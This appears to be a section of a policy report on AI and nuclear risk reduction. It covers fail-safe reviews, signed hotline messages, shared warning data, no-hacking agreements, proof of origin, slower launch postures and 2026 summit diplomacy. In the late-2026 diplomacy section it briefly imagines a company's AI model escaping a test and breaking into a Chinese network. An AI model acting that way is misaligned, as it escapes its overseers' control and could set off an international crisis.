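In a fail-safe review, a country inspects its own nuclear forces for ways someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. The term "fail-safe" goes back to the 1950s. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) quotes a 1958 US Air Force memorandum about sending bombers toward their targets during an alert. The crews would complete the attack only if they received a specific instruction to continue, so a breakdown in communications would stop it.

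Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* lists typical safeguards such as coded locks, switches that prevent a detonation, and a rule that no single person can launch a weapon. These protect mainly against accidents and rogue officers. According to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Failsafe Factsheet* (2022), the review that Congress ordered in the 2022 defense act went beyond such safeguards to cover NC3 and the systems that detect and assess an attack, and it aimed in part to prevent nuclear use in response to a false warning.

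An independent commission carried out the only earlier American review, in 1990–92. Its only publicly known result is that the Navy added coded control devices to its Trident submarine missiles in the late 1990s. The devices make it harder for a crew to launch without permission, but would not prevent a launch if a president gave a valid order in response to a false alarm.

The second review ended in 2024. In October 2025, Berghofer assumed that Congress had not yet heard the results, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped get the review written into law, reports that Congress has heard them. The Trump administration had not said publicly by then whether it would act on the findings.

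No other country is known to have done a comprehensive review. France comes closest to explaining its safeguards in public. Its defense code separates the people responsible for the security of the weapons from those who would carry out an order, and the government reports to parliament on the arrangement. Britain has a group that monitors its deterrent for vulnerabilities but publishes very little about the group's work.

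#### What AI adds

In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for a new kind of review that accounts for AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that people made the important judgments and that engineers could test the technology adequately. The organization doubts that these assumptions still hold. It also points out that people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

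Reviewers would therefore have to look beyond the nuclear forces to the intelligence, cyber and targeting work that supports them. They could, for example, trace each claim in a sample presidential briefing back to a sensor or a named analyst, and note where an AI model had summarized or combined the evidence. They would also have to repeat the reviews much more often. The two American reviews ended 32 years apart, and developers now replace their AI models within months. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was already "integral" to the command's mission, according to Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

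A government's secret review of its own nuclear systems can make other countries safer even if they don't trust that government. If Russia repairs a faulty warning satellite, Americans are safer whether or not they hear about it. Participants at a 2024 London roundtable noted that such reviews need no negotiation, treaty or verification (European Leadership Network, 2025), so a government can start one even when relations with its rivals are terrible. A more serious problem than secrecy is that officials may ignore the findings. Before the Wyoming outage, the Air Force had not carried out some recommendations from 1998.

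### Hotlines and signed messages

The United States and the Soviet Union opened their first hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban Missile Crisis harder to resolve. It carried text instead of voices, which gave translators time and reduced the risk of misunderstanding. Text has a further advantage now that anyone can clone a voice. The two sides can also attach a cryptographic signature to each message, a code that only someone with the sender's secret key can produce, so an impostor like the one who called Zardari in 2008 would have to steal the key.

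In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. This would cover a hacker's intrusion into an early-warning network, although the agreement was probably not written with hackers in mind.

A hotline helps only if both sides use it. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not promptly told it about the accident, which India admitted publicly only two days later. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from the US defense secretary. Direct contact has also succeeded. In May 2025, Indian and Pakistani generals agreed by phone to stop fighting.

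A hotline message may be untrue even if it really comes from the other government. A government preparing an attack would deny it as firmly as an innocent one, so a denial alone is weak evidence. The caller has to offer to do something an attacker would be reluctant to do, such as recall bombers or return mobile missiles to their bases.

In the earlier example of a severe crisis, one alarm implied a 91% chance of attack. Suppose an innocent rival would take such a step 80% of the time and an attacker only 10% of the time. With these invented numbers, seeing the step would cut the chance of attack to about 56%. That is still frightening, but it gives a leader a much better reason to wait. Once missiles appear to be in flight, there may be too little time for this, so hotlines are more useful before an alarm than during one.

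### Comparing warning data

Governments could also show each other what their sensors detect. For a few weeks around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers watched warning data together in Colorado, in case the Y2K computer bug caused a false alarm. That June, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a permanent center in Moscow. Disputes over taxes and legal liability held it up at first, and it never opened.

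Military officers have good reasons to dislike exchanging launch data. The data could reveal how good their sensors are, and a country planning an attack could supply false data. A center can reveal less about the sensors by sharing only the time, place and direction of each launch. There is no easy way to prevent false data, so the exchange works best against accidents and third parties, when both governments want to know the truth.

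Notices also have to reach the people who need them. Norway had told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket in January 1995, but the message did not get to the Russian radar crews, and they raised an alarm that reached President Yeltsin.

AI could help each country check its own warnings. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force, which would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Other programs could look for unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor. Such checks might catch accidents like those at NORAD, but a forger who knew which readings would pass would try to imitate them.

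### Agreements not to hack nuclear systems

In 2014, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed that nuclear powers agree not to hack one another's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 to a similar ban on physical attacks against each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of the sites every January. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, banned interference with the satellites each side used to check compliance, until it expired in February 2026.

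Intelligence agencies would object that they need access to a rival's networks to learn whether an attack is coming. They would also have no way to verify that the rival had stopped hacking, and entanglement makes it hard to say which networks are off-limits. The best reply is that a spy caught inside a warning system during a crisis may provoke the attack the agency hoped to predict. Each government therefore has some reason to stay out even if it suspects the other of cheating.

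Terrorists and criminals would not be parties to the agreement, but it might still make their intrusions less dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival state is behind eight of every ten intrusions into a country's nuclear networks. If the rival gave up six of its eight, it would be behind only two of the remaining four, and officials who found an intruder would have more reason to suspect someone else. This helps only if officials believe the rival is mostly keeping its word. Otherwise, they may see the intrusion as a betrayal as well as a threat. Limiting access to the most capable AI models can delay some of the groups that no agreement covers, but probably not for long.

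### Proof of origin

A satellite or camera can digitally sign each picture as it takes it, which lets analysts detect later changes. For text, intelligence agencies can keep a record of the source of each claim and which sentences a model wrote. With such a record, commanders would have known that the main finding about the Chinese ship came from a chatbot.

Proof of origin does not show that a claim is true. In May 2025, a false report of heavy damage to Karachi's port appeared on the port's genuine account, and a digital signature might only have made it more convincing. Most bystanders' videos will have no signature, so a missing one is suspicious only when the material should have been signed, such as a picture supposedly from the country's own satellite.

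Agencies also hide their sources from many of their own readers, for good reason. A small office with full access could check the sources and tell commanders how far to trust each claim without revealing where it came from. But this office could become another bottleneck in a crisis.

### More time to decide

Governments can also make their forces slower to launch, so that a false alarm is less dangerous. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off round-the-clock alert, so crews no longer wait beside armed aircraft as they did during the 1980 alarms. In 2013, President Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch on warning in its plans, though he kept the option.

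A president could go further and refuse to launch until a nuclear weapon has exploded. Officers recognized the NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980 as false within minutes, so a president who waited half an hour for missiles to land would have learned that the alarm was false. The earlier estimate of yearly risk depended heavily on the chance that leaders would launch, and waiting lowers that chance more directly than the other safeguards do.

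The objection to waiting is that a real attack could destroy the silos or kill the president before the United States launched its missiles. The United States could still retaliate from its submarines, but countries with few or no missile submarines would take a bigger risk by waiting. Su and colleagues warn that fear of falling behind in AI could push some states toward launch on warning.

Another proposal is to remove warheads from missiles or disable the missiles in some other way that takes hours to reverse. Critics worry that during a crisis both sides would race to make their missiles usable again, and each would interpret the other's work as preparation for war. A policy of waiting avoids that race because it leaves the weapons as they are. This also means a rival cannot check that the policy is real, but the policy still protects against the country's own false alarms.

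### Diplomacy in late 2026

At the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi in Washington, the two governments agreed to open a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The summit produced no rule on military AI. The channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network. Without it, Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for an American military operation.

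When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Vladimir Putin joined them. The three leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not mention AI. It also sets no date for the dialogue and does not commit them to reducing their arsenals, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals, so its promise of a dialogue still has some value.

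A wider agreement on AI looks unlikely for now. On the day the declaration appeared, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported how widely the two leaders disagreed.

The NPT brings together many more countries, but its review conferences work by consensus, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document. Ahead of the conference scheduled for spring 2026, Berghofer urged France and Britain to submit papers on how they keep their weapons safe, hoping that other nuclear states would follow. The treaty's reach is also limited, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

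The work on military crisis communications is probably the most valuable of these efforts, but only if both sides answer when called. They could test this easily by placing unannounced calls when there is no crisis and recording how long each side takes to reply.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human-control pledge | A machine launches weapons by itself | A leader believes a false warning |
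| Fail-safe review | Faulty equipment or weak procedures allow a mistaken or unauthorized launch | Officials ignore the findings, or reviewers do not know what to look for |
| Hotline with signed messages | An impostor or a hidden third party turns two states against each other | The real government lies or does not answer |
| Shared warning data | One country's sensors report a launch that never happened | A government planning an attack supplies false data |
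| Agreement not to hack NC3 | A rival's spying looks like preparation for an attack | A terrorist or criminal breaks in |
| Proof of origin | An altered picture or a chatbot's guess passes for checked intelligence | A genuine source is wrong |
| Slower launch posture | Leaders launch before they can discover that an alarm is false | Leaders strike first because they expect an attack, with no alarm at all |
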